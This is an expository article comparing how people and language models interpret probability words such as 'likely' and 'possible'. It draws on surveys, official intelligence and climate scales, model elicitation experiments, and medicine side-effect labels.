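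Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies used different instructions and question formats, but the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between them, and translation into other languages had mild effects. Mosteller and Youtz also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%. Participants did not treat even the extreme words as absolute, rating "certain" at 95% and "impossible" at 1% on average.

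The figures below come from two recent online surveys. Fagen-Ulmschneider surveyed 123 people, mostly undergraduates. Kucharski published a dataset in *CAPphrase* in 2026 from a quiz that more than 5,000 people took. Thimons (2026) calculated medians and ranges from that dataset in *Tidy Tuesday*.

| Phrase | 123 people: median (middle half of answers) | 5,174 people: median (middle 80% of answers) |
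|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% (90–98%) | 95% (90–99%) |
| Highly likely | 90% (80–95%) | 90% (75–95%) |
| Likely | 70% (65–75%) | 75% (60–85%) |
| Probable | 70% (60–75%) | 75% (60–85%) |
| Realistic possibility | not asked | 60% (25–80%) |
| About even | 50% (50–50%) | 50% (50–50%) |
| Might happen | not asked | 40% (15–60%) |
| Unlikely | 20% (10–30%) | 20% (5–30%) |
| Almost no chance | 2% (1–5%) | 2% (1–10%) |

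The second column of ranges is wider partly because it covers more of the answers. The medians match except for "likely" and "probable", which are five points higher in the larger survey. This difference affects comparisons between a language model and "the human meaning" of a word. A model that reads "likely" as 75% would match the median of the larger survey but be five points above that of the smaller one. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, took the smaller survey's medians as the consensus, and Wang and colleagues drew on the same 123 people.

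The answers are also precise only to about five points. In the smaller survey, 86% of responses ended in 0 or 5, and in the larger one, a fifth of the participants rounded every number they gave. Neither sample represents the public. Most of Kucharski's participants were native English speakers, many were highly educated, and they chose to take a quiz about probability. Differences between groups within that sample were small, though. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski estimates that an American's number for a phrase is about 1.03 times a Briton's.

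Readers disagree more about some probability words than others, and this disagreement adds to their expected Brier score. In the larger survey, the standard deviation was about 10 percentage points for "likely" and 20 for "realistic possibility", so the variance adds about 0.01 to the score for "likely" and 0.04 for "realistic possibility".

### Why "possible" splits readers

Unlike the other expressions that Mosteller and Youtz reviewed, "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent had already explained this by distinguishing two usages. In one, "possible" means only that something is neither certain nor impossible, with no indication of the odds. It is possible in this sense for any of ten horses in a race to win, however small its chance. In the other usage, "possible" comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible" and means a low probability, below 40,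 30 or 20 percent.

These usages are hard to tell apart in a survey that requires a number. The most common answer for "possibly" among Wark's analysts was 50%, but only 53% of them answered within 10 points of it. Wark also recorded a range as its midpoint, so Kent's own reading of "possible", 10 to 90%, would have been recorded as 50%. Some of the analysts recorded at 50% may have meant an even chance, and others that they had no idea. A calibration test that gives "possible" a single value has the same problem, since it attributes an estimate to a speaker who may only have declined to rule something out.

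Adding an adjective to "possible" makes its meaning less clear. Kent wanted the word used without adjectives such as "serious" or "distinct", because they move it from the low end of the scale to an unspecified higher point. British intelligence now officially defines "realistic possibility" as 40–50%. In Kucharski's survey, that phrase had the widest spread of the 19 tested. Its median was 60%, but a tenth of participants put it at 25% or lower and another tenth put it at 80% or higher. "Could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" all had a median of 40%, and when asked whether "could" or "might" was more probable, participants split almost evenly.

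### What moves a reading apart from the word

The figures in the table are for phrases on their own. In a sentence, the reader also knows what the event is and who is talking. Wark also tested some of the phrases in sentences from intelligence documents, and the most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the bare phrases. Wintle and colleagues got a similar result. Their participants read "likely" as 75% on average when it stood alone and 73% in sentences from intelligence reports.

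People read "likely" as a lower number in some other topics. Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research by Budescu and colleagues in which people read "likely" in sentences about climate change as 54% on average. In avalanche forecasts the average was 59%. The studies had different participants and asked different questions, so the topic may not account for the whole gap. Training does not seem to remove the effect of context, since weather forecasters who have learned to associate particular numbers with particular phrases still vary as much as other people in how they interpret the phrases when the context changes.

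**Base rates.** A probability word such as "likely" can suggest a lower number for a rare event than for a common one, perhaps because readers take it to mean "likely for something of this kind". The number of possible outcomes can have a similar effect. Teigen points out that if everyone in a raffle holds one ticket, each person has an "even chance" of winning, and that chance is far below 50%.

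Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, surveyed 19 of the 24 professional forecasters at the Scottish Avalanche Information Service. Public forecasts use phrases such as "triggering is likely", and the forecasters estimated how many of 100 slopes described that way would avalanche. Ten of them said 50 or fewer. All 19 answers fell between 8 and 64, with a mean of 48. Answers ranged from 2 to 50 for "possible" and from 28 to 90 for "very likely".

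The wording of the question partly explains these low readings. Ebert and colleagues also surveyed people who use the forecasts, mostly experienced winter sports enthusiasts, and randomly gave them one of three versions of the question. Those asked to imagine 100 slopes put "likely" at 50 on average, close to the forecasters. Asking for a percentage chance or a degree of certainty produced higher numbers, and the average over all three versions was 59. A survey that asks only for percentages may therefore overstate what people would say if they thought in frequencies. The relation between "likely" and "very likely" was more stable. The average for "very likely" was 79, close to the 80 that the halving rule predicts from 59.

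The forecasters may also have been thinking of the actual avalanche risk. The danger scale uses "triggering is likely" for its second-highest level, and Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of triggering an avalanche at that level is at most 10%. A forecaster who knows this has a reason to put "likely" well below 50%.

**Severity.** The same forecasters might hesitate to call a 10% chance of an avalanche "unlikely", although that is the normal word for 10%. Ebert and colleagues suggest that when a mistake could be fatal, the normal word can be misleading or even irresponsible. A speaker who picks a stronger word as a warning is using it for a lower probability than usual. Listeners will overestimate the risk unless they expect this and adjust for it.

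**Politeness.** Tact has the opposite effect. Teigen describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and who reserve "probably" for cases where they are almost sure. Patients often recognise the understatement and revise the probability upwards, but those who take the doctor literally come away too optimistic. Severity can therefore raise or lower the probability a listener infers, depending on whether the listener thinks the speaker is giving a warning or softening bad news.

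**Direction.** Probability phrases also draw attention either to the event or to its absence, a property that Teigen calls directionality. One test has people complete a sentence explaining why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning, or why it is "uncertain" that she will win. They mention her strengths after "a chance" and her opponent's after "uncertain". The choice of phrase can depend on what the speaker believed before. Speakers tend to call a 60% probability "probable" if it has risen from 30%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%.

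A phrase's direction can change a decision even when people's numerical reading of it stays the same. Teigen and Brun described a migraine patient who was considering a new and controversial treatment. When told there was "some possibility" that the treatment would help, nearly everyone advised her to try it. Only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, although people put both phrases at about 30–35%. Among those given a number instead of a phrase, 58% recommended the treatment. A survey that collected only numerical readings would treat the two phrases as synonyms and miss their different effects on the advice people gave.

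People also agree less on what negative phrases mean. In their experiment, Wintle and colleagues found that best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had standard deviations of about 21 points, against 13 for "likely" and "very likely". They suggest that people notice events more when they happen than when they don't, and so get less practice with "unlikely".

### Official scales and how well readers follow them

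Kent's attempt to standardize the vocabulary failed in his own time, according to the CIA's later note on his essay. But tables of defined probability words spread after US intelligence agencies adopted common analytic standards in 2007, and the CIA's *Review War and Chance* describes including one in every national estimate as routine. The current US scale is part of a directive known as ICD 203. NATO has its own scale, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

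| Phrase | IPCC | NATO | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 66–100% | 60–90% | 55–80% |
| "Very unlikely" (NATO: "highly unlikely") | 0–10% | Below 10% | 5–20% |

A 57% probability is "likely" only on the US scale, and a 95% probability is "likely" only on the IPCC scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, with "very likely" (90–100%) falling inside "likely", so an IPCC author can correctly use either term for 95%. But an ordinary reader would assume that an author who wrote "likely" had a reason not to write "very likely".

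Expert panels usually draw up such scales, and Teigen notes that hardly anyone checks whether the audience understands them. Wintle and colleagues tested this for the US scale. They showed 924 people, a little over half of them in Australia, eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. After each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the official table, and a third could see the official range by hovering over the phrase. The fourth group saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

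The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one. If a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) of the 19 they cover together (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| How participants saw the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
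| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Holding the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures understate people's agreement with the official ranges, because the measure penalises narrow answers as well as wrong ones. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80% but scores an overlap of only 60%. The second column is easier to interpret. It shows that people's best estimates were outside the official range about four times in ten without help, and almost one time in five even with the range printed beside the word.

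The link and the mouse-over text had little effect, mainly because people ignored them. Only 47% of the participants with a link clicked on it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight statements. Even among people who used the mouse-over text at least once, the overlap was 49%, well below the result for brackets. People who were better with numbers followed the scale somewhat more closely, and political views had almost no effect.

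Readers do much worse with the IPCC's scale. Budescu and colleagues, whose research Wintle and colleagues use for comparison, found that readers' best estimates were inside the IPCC's range 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with a table and 30% with the range in the sentence. Readers' answers were related to their beliefs about climate change and their political ideology. The way the scale is written probably also contributed. The IPCC writes "likely" as ">66%", and other research has found that people's readings are less drawn towards 50% when they see both ends of the range, as in "66–100%".

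Another approach is to base the scale on how readers interpret the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived ranges for the IPCC's phrases from people's answers and found that these communicated better than the official ones. Wintle and colleagues built a similar scale from how 809 people read the bare phrases. It was already fairly close to the US scale, except that people's readings of "almost no chance" and "almost certainly" were less extreme. Wintle and colleagues caution that averaged answers tend to drift away from 0 and 100%, so a scale built from them may leave an agency that deals with rare disasters without a word for a 1% risk.

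### Typical meanings and actual frequencies

A large enough survey can establish what number a word suggests to a group of people, how much they disagree, and how both change with the context, but not how often the events described by that word happen. Ebert and colleagues could ask every skier in Scotland what "triggering is likely" means, and the answer might still be near 59%. If the actual chance is at most 10%, as estimated, most of those skiers would expect far too many avalanches.

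Wintle and colleagues also caution that people may not know how they themselves use probability words. An analyst who tells a researcher that "likely" means 70% may use it in reports for events they would put at 55% or 90%.

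## Elicitation experiments: what language models take the same words to mean

Researchers can also put the survey question to a language model. They give it a word such as "likely", alone or in a sentence, ask for a number between 0 and 100, and compare its answer with people's answers. The result depends a good deal on how they ask. They can ask what the word means, how probable a speaker who used it thinks the event is, or how probable the model itself rates the event after reading the sentence, and the model may give a different number for each.

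Older models could not answer any of these questions, so in 2022 Sileo and Moens tested them indirectly. They described a scene, such as a man in a white shirt taking a picture, and wrote two continuations. One used a probability word that fitted the scene ("It is certain that a man takes a picture") and the other used a word at least 40 percentage points off ("It is unlikely that a man takes a picture"). GPT-2, a model from 2019, assigned the higher probability to the fitting sentence in 46% of cases and RoBERTa in 53%. Guessing would score 50%, and two human annotators averaged about 90%. RoBERTa reached 84% after training on examples of the task.

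### Ten models and 94 people

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gave the same task to people and to ten language models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The models have since been superseded, but the design is still worth following because it separates what a speaker thinks from what the reader thinks.

Each item was a sentence such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", followed by a question about how probable Sonia thinks rain is. The items used 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", and 60 statements that nobody could check, such as that the speaker's boss owns a blue car. Respondents could therefore rely only on the probability word. The 94 respondents, all in the United States, answered in multiples of five and saw each expression twice.

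Their answers give a reference distribution for each expression. Belem and colleagues score a new answer by the share of these human answers that match it exactly, and call the score proportional agreement. If $P(k \mid u)$ is the share of human answers to expression $u$ that equal $k$, a respondent who answers $k_1, \dots, k_n$ for that expression scores

$$\text{PA}(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(k_i \mid u)$$

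The score for each expression is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen human answer is the same number as the respondent's. The overall score is the average over the 14 expressions. The highest possible score depends on how much people agree. For "almost certain", 61% of the human answers were the same number, so a respondent who always gives that number scores 61. For "possible", GPT-4 scored only 15.

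| Respondent | Proportional agreement | Average distance from the human mean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer every time | 27.6 | |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 5.6 |
| One person, on average | 17.6 | 8.9 |
| OLMo 7B, a small open model | 11.1 | 21.4 |

Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person. Belem and colleagues could not explain where the ability came from, since they found no similar task in the public datasets that developers use for later training.

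The score favours respondents who give the same answer every time, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 interprets these words in a more human way than people do. Suppose 40% of people read a word as 70%, 30% as 60% and 30% as 80%. A model that always answers 70% scores 40. A model that imitates people perfectly, giving each answer as often as they do, scores 34 (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34), as does the average person. Always giving the most common answer earns the highest score, and GPT-4 came close to doing that.

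### When the statement is true or false

Belem and colleagues then replaced the uncheckable statements with true and false statements based on easy trivia questions, such as "New York is known as the Big Apple" and "New York is known as the Big Orange". The task was still to estimate how probable the speaker thinks the statement is. Whether the statement is true should not affect the answer, because "likely" describes the speaker's confidence.

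Proportional agreement was 0.9 points lower in a new group of 89 people than in the first group, while the models' agreement fell by 4.3 points on average. The six best models gave numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones with the same word. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. This may be because the word conveys so little about the odds that the models rely on their own knowledge instead. In a repeat with 400 statements from school science tests, nine of the ten models showed gaps of between 6 and 17 points.

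The models were apparently mixing the speaker's confidence with their own, which matters whenever someone asks a model to pass on another person's judgement. In an example from June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two invented news passages in which scientists called their finding "probable". When the finding was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it. When the finding was a link between early vaccination and autism, ChatGPT wrote that the study suggests a "possible link". Readers might prefer the weaker second headline because the claim is false, but they could not tell from the headlines alone that the scientists had used the same word in both passages.

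### Seventeen phrases, in English and Chinese

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) came to a much less favourable conclusion in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint of the study, which *npj Complexity* published in 2026.

Tang and colleagues took the 17 phrases from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of 123 people and put each into 15 short sentences. They gave a model statements such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked, "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?" For each phrase, they compared the model's 15 answers with the 123 survey answers using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher.

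GPT-4's answers differed from people's on 12 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5's differed on 11. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because 17 tests at a 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average. GPT-4's median differed from the survey's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". Its answers did not detectably differ from people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even". The older GPT-3.5 was usually closer to people's answers than GPT-4 was.

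The design may account for some of the gap. The survey participants saw each phrase on its own and said what it meant, while the models saw it in a sentence and gave their own probability for the event. Some events, such as a museum getting crowded at weekends, are plausible whatever the phrase, and the results for true and false trivia statements showed that a model's own view of an event can affect its answer.

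Tang and colleagues also tested ten sentences about a person's habits, such as taking the bus to work, once with "he" and once with "she". The pronoun made almost no difference within any one model, but the spread of answers differed from that for the original sentences. For phrases such as "highly unlikely" and "highly likely", the GPT models gave the same number for all ten sentences. GPT-3.5's answers for a few phrases also moved by four or five points. This comparison with the original sentences changes the topic as well as the pronoun, so it is weak evidence of an effect of gender.

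Larger differences appeared in Chinese. When Tang and colleagues translated the 15 sentences, the median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models, and the median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. Translation could explain shifts this large, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect". ERNIE-4, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text, was 40 points away from the survey on "we doubt" and differed from it on 12 of the 17 phrases. But the survey was in English. As Belem and colleagues point out, Chinese speakers may give the translated phrases different numbers, in which case a model that matched them would look wrong. Telling a model's error from a difference between the languages would require a survey in Chinese.

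### Nineteen newer models

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, is the most recent of these experiments and tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It presented 11 words with no surrounding sentence, so the models had no particular event to assess. The prompt asked for the probability that "the event described by the word" will happen and explained the scale at length, because in trial runs some models had treated high numbers as low probabilities. Each model answered ten times per word.

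Petridis and colleagues compared the models' estimates with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 older studies. The words were in the same order in both sets of averages, and nearly all the models' estimates matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and about 37% for people. The models' estimates also differed most from one another for this word.

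The human figure for "possible" is also uncertain. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people read and used the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Wark's intelligence analysts most often answered 50% for the related word "possibly". A model's answer of 51% is therefore well above the human average for "possible" but close to the analysts' most common answer for "possibly".

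Most of the other words were also higher than in the human averages. The size of this shift can be worked out from pairs of opposites. If "likely" meant 80% and "unlikely" 20%, the two would add up to 100. Human averages add up to less, and the models' averages are in between:

| Pair | People: sum of the two averages | Models: sum of the two averages | Average upward shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
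| "Very unlikely" and "very likely" | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| "Improbable" and "probable" | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| "Unlikely" and "likely" | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

The size of this difference between models and people depends on which human survey is used. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that the older studies may no longer reflect how people read these words. In the survey of 123 people, the medians for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 90, and in Kucharski's survey of more than 5,000 they add up to 95, almost the same as the models' sum. The shift for this pair might nearly disappear when models are compared with the newest human data, although medians and averages are not strictly comparable.

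Positive and negative expressions both shifted upwards, and negative ones such as "unlikely" and "improbable" shifted by 2.1 points more on average across the 19 models. However, the median difference was only 0.9 points, and the result was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.067 on another). When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the difference was no longer significant. The abstract reports "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions", but in the body of the paper Petridis and colleagues call the extra shift "suggestive rather than established", which fits their numbers better.

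### What asking for an explanation does

Petridis and colleagues repeated the experiment for every word, this time asking for three or four sentences of reasoning. Each model's ten answers generally became more alike, but the models differed more from one another, and the upward shift remained. A few smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, moved further from people on "possible" and "probable".

Some explanations showed that a model had lost track of the task. When asked about "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap version of GPT-5.4, sometimes reasoned to an answer near zero, sometimes defaulted to 50% for lack of context, and at least once gave 90%. An open-weight OpenAI model put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Averages over ten answers can hide such mistakes, and a researcher who saw only the 1% might have thought the model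 interpreted the phrase strangely.

"Possible" was an exception. Several of the larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave almost the same number every time when they answered without an explanation, but their numbers varied much more when they explained their answers. Writing out the reasoning may have led them to different senses of the word on different tries, such as Kent's "neither certain nor impossible" and "has a low probability". Ten answers per model are too few to tell whether the answers fall into two groups.

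### The round trip from number to word and back

The prompts so far all start from a word. Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model interprets probability words the same way it uses them. They picked a random number between 0 and 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they asked what number that word or phrase stands for. If a model turns 83 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 90, the round-trip error is 7. Each model made 150 round trips.

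The average error means little without something to compare it with. A model that ignored the input and always came back with 50 would have an average error of 25, so anything above that is worse than not reading the question. At the other end, a model that only ever returns a few different numbers cannot reach zero. If it returns $k$ numbers, spaced evenly, each one covers a stretch of the scale $100/k$ wide. A random starting number is on average a quarter of that width away from the nearest one, so the lowest possible average error is

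$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.47 | 4.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

GPT-5.5's error is about three points larger than its limited set of numbers makes unavoidable. Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than always answering 50. To test whether these models' answers depended on the input, Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's starting and returned numbers 5,000 times and counted how often a random pairing had an error as low as the real one. This happened in about 10% of the shuffles for Mistral-7B, so its round trips are statistically hard to tell from chance. It almost never happened for GPT-5.4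 nano, so that model's answers did depend on the input, but it made such large mistakes in turning words back into numbers that it still did worse than always answering 50.

Model size seems to affect the error more than release date does. Within the GPT-5 family, the error rises from 4.63 for the full model to 8.98 for a "mini" version and 26.77 for "nano", while full-size versions released at different times are all between 4.49 and 7.15. There are too few models per family to prove this.

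A model can have a low round-trip error and still use words differently from people. If it used "likely" for a 30% probability and also interpreted "likely" as 30%, it would have no round-trip error, but readers would misunderstand it. The test is useful for detecting the opposite problem, in which a model's interpretation of a word looks normal but doesn't predict when the model uses it.

### Why the studies sound opposed

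Belem and colleagues report that GPT-4 agrees with people's typical answers more closely than most individuals do, while Tang and colleagues report that it differs from people on most phrases. The two studies differ in their questions and share only six expressions, but even identical data could have supported both conclusions.

| Study | What the model had to estimate | What its answers were compared with |
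|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | How probable the speaker thinks the event is | Answers of 94 people to the same question |
| Tang and colleagues | How probable the event is, given the statement | Answers of 123 people who saw the phrase alone |
| *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* | How probable an event is if this word describes it | Averages from 20 older studies |

Suppose people's readings of a word form a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about the spread for "likely" in Kucharski's survey. A model that always answers 75% is closer to the average than about 62% of people are. But if it gives that answer for 15 sentences, a Mann-Whitney test against 123 such people yields a p-value of about 0.02, which a researcher would report as a significant difference. The test checks for a consistent difference of any size and doesn't measure how large it is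 compared with the differences among people.

The test also treats the 15 answers as if they came from 15 separate respondents, when they all come from one model at a setting that removes nearly all randomness. A researcher can get more matching answers from such a model by writing more sentences, and with enough of them even a small gap becomes statistically significant. The 12 phrases are still good evidence that GPT-4's readings centre on different values from the survey's. The size of the gaps is more informative than the number of phrases, and the 15-point gap for "likely" is large.

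Petridis and colleagues compare averages, which can make models look more human than either of the other methods would. The average of nineteen models can be close to the human average even if the models disagree with one another, but a user talks to only one of them.

GPT-4's answers varied much less than people's, a difference the headline results do not fully show. In the experiment with uncheckable statements, the middle half of people's answers to an expression covered 15 points on average, compared with 1.15 for GPT-4. Some narrowing is inevitable, since one person answering 60 times would also vary less than a crowd. Adding randomness to a model's output does not reliably bring its spread closer to people's. At a higher randomness setting, GPT-4's range stayed at 1.15 points, while GPT-4o's rose to 39, far wider than people's.

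A model can therefore match people's average reading of a word without showing how much their readings vary. A doctor could ask GPT-4 a hundred times how patients will interpret "possible" and get nearly the same number each time, even though some patients think of 10% and others of 50%. For this reason, Belem and colleagues question using models in place of human participants in experiments. Variation in readings also adds to readers' expected Brier score. If the readings follow a bell-shaped distribution and the middle half spans 15 percentage points, the addition is about 0.012. An estimate based on GPT-4's answers would put it below 0.0001.

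### From reading a word to using it

These experiments measure how a model interprets a probability word, but a person who talks to a chatbot is affected by how the model uses it. In the experiment that compared models with the survey, the models received sentences that already contained "likely" and returned numbers, so they never chose the word themselves. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, a popular account of the study with Tang and Shen, gives the example of a model whose "likely" stands for 80%, although people take it to mean about 65%. Its headline makes a general claim about use, that chatbots "mean 80% when they say 'likely'".

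For the stronger models, the round-trip test partly supports the inference. When GPT-5 is given a number, picks a word for it and later converts that word back to a number, the result is within five points of the original on average. But the test supplies the number, without a subject. In ordinary use, the model also has to estimate the probability from the evidence, and the subject can affect which word it chooses.

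Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested a case closer to ordinary use. They gave nine models a set of simulated predictions about a topic such as cancer, floods or restaurants, and had them pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Most of the models were small, but GPT-5.4 was also included. The models usually picked the same phrase when given the same input again. But they sometimes described a lower probability with a phrase that implies a higher one, and changing only the topic could change their choice. Adding the exact probability to the prompt reduced the effect of the topic but did not eliminate the errors.

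When a model hedges about its own answers, the hedges come without numbers, so the confidence behind them has to be estimated. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model had used a given hedge. A model could do well by this measure even if it used a word quite differently from people, provided it used the word consistently.

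The models did not use hedges consistently across different kinds of questions. GPT-5's average confidence for a hedge on one set of questions differed from its confidence in new sentences with that hedge by an average of 11 points when the sentences came from the same set, and 26 points when they came from a different set. A "probably" in answers about medicine may therefore not express the same confidence as a "probably" in answers about history. GPT-5 was also among the models that did best on the round trip, so a poor grasp of what the words mean does not explain its inconsistency.

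Gemini 3.1 Pro looks better, at 8 points within a set and 12 across sets, but probably because it used weak and strong hedges at almost the same internal confidence. Within each set of questions, the average confidences for its different hedges had a standard deviation of only about 8% of their mean. This similarity makes the confidence behind a word easy to predict, but it also means the choice of word tells the reader very little. Closely grouped averages were common among the 13 models, although their confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

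Even the order of the hedges is less stable when models use them than when they interpret them. Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the options, and much of the apparent consistency in most models' rankings across question sets came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without that option, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) had already reported that models struggle to distinguish hedges and order them consistently across datasets. Duan and colleagues also find that the values for hedges that best fit models' own records differ from human ones.

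Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence, which may have produced hedges that the models would not otherwise have written. Still, the results differ greatly from those of the elicitation experiments. Models that rank "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" correctly when asked about them do not reliably keep such words in order when expressing their own uncertainty.

This affects what practical advice a model's readings can support. Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will tend to underestimate the probability the model assigns to them, because models read the word as a higher number than people do. The warning holds if the model means the same probability when it writes "unlikely" as when it reads it. That is a reasonable assumption when a strong model is putting a figure from a medicine leaflet into words, which resembles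 the first half of the round trip. If the model has no figure and is hedging because it is unsure of its own answer, its reading of "unlikely" is poor evidence of its confidence, and adjusting the patient's estimate by a few points could make it worse.

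## Tests in which the correct probability is known in advance

Some probabilities are known before anyone asks a model about them. A regulation may define what "common" means, a census may record how many people in a given group earn more than $50,000, or a researcher may count the share of numbers in a list that meet some condition. Nobody has to judge what the correct probability is, so any error comes from either the model's choice of number or word or the way people read it, and a researcher can measure each separately.

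### Side-effect labels

European Commission guidance from 1998 assigns a frequency range to each term that medicine leaflets use for how common a side effect is. A "very rare" side effect, for example, affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, and a "very common" one affects at least 1 in 10. Readers do not know these definitions. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay adults and pooled the numbers that participants gave for such terms.

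In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about ten of the words (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025). Newer models have since replaced these. The questions were written as if by a patient, and varied in whether the condition was mild or severe and whether the patient sounded anxious. In one experiment the chatbots could answer freely, and in another they had to give a single number. The chatbot figures below are for mild conditions and calm wording.

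| Label | European definition | People's average | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |

For the first three labels, every chatbot's number is above the official range. "Very common" has no upper limit, so its range includes 64.8%, but also numbers as low as 12%. People also give "common" and "very common" almost the same number on average, although the figure for "very common" comes from only three studies.

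Suppose that a medicine gives 5% of patients a headache. Under the European definition, "common" is the correct label for this side effect. A reader who takes the word to mean 58.7% overestimates the risk almost twelvefold. The writer means 5%, which matches the observed frequency, so the label has no calibration error and the whole 53.7-point gap is between the writer and the reader. This reader's expected Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for someone who ignores the leaflet and says 50%.

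Of the four labels, "rare" would give readers the impression closest to the true risk of 5%, since they take it to mean 10%. But the guidance reserves "rare" for risks of at most 0.1%. No label in the table both follows the guidance and suggests a risk close to 5% to readers. A patient who asks a chatbot and is told 36.2% will still expect a headache about seven times as often as it occurs. Printing "5%" avoids the problem, though perhaps only if the label is removed, because a randomised trial by Knapp, Gardner and Woolf, one of the studies in the review, found that combining words with numbers increases the perceived risk of side effects.

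Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were closer to lay readers than to the guidance. This is true of Gemini, which put "common" at 65.5%, but not of Claude, which put it at 16.5%, 6.5 points above the official limit and 42 points below people's average. For "rare", the chatbots' average is slightly closer to the official limit in percentage points (4.1 away, against 5.8 from people's average). As a ratio, it is closer to people's average, at a little under half of that average but 42 times the limit. For risks this small, the ratio probably matters more to a patient.

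The comparison with people is also imprecise, because the 58.7% comes from studies that did not specify how severe the side effect was. In studies that specified a mild side effect, people's average for "common" was 50.5%, closer to the chatbots' 36.2%. People's average for "rare" was 14.1%, further from the chatbots' 4.2%.

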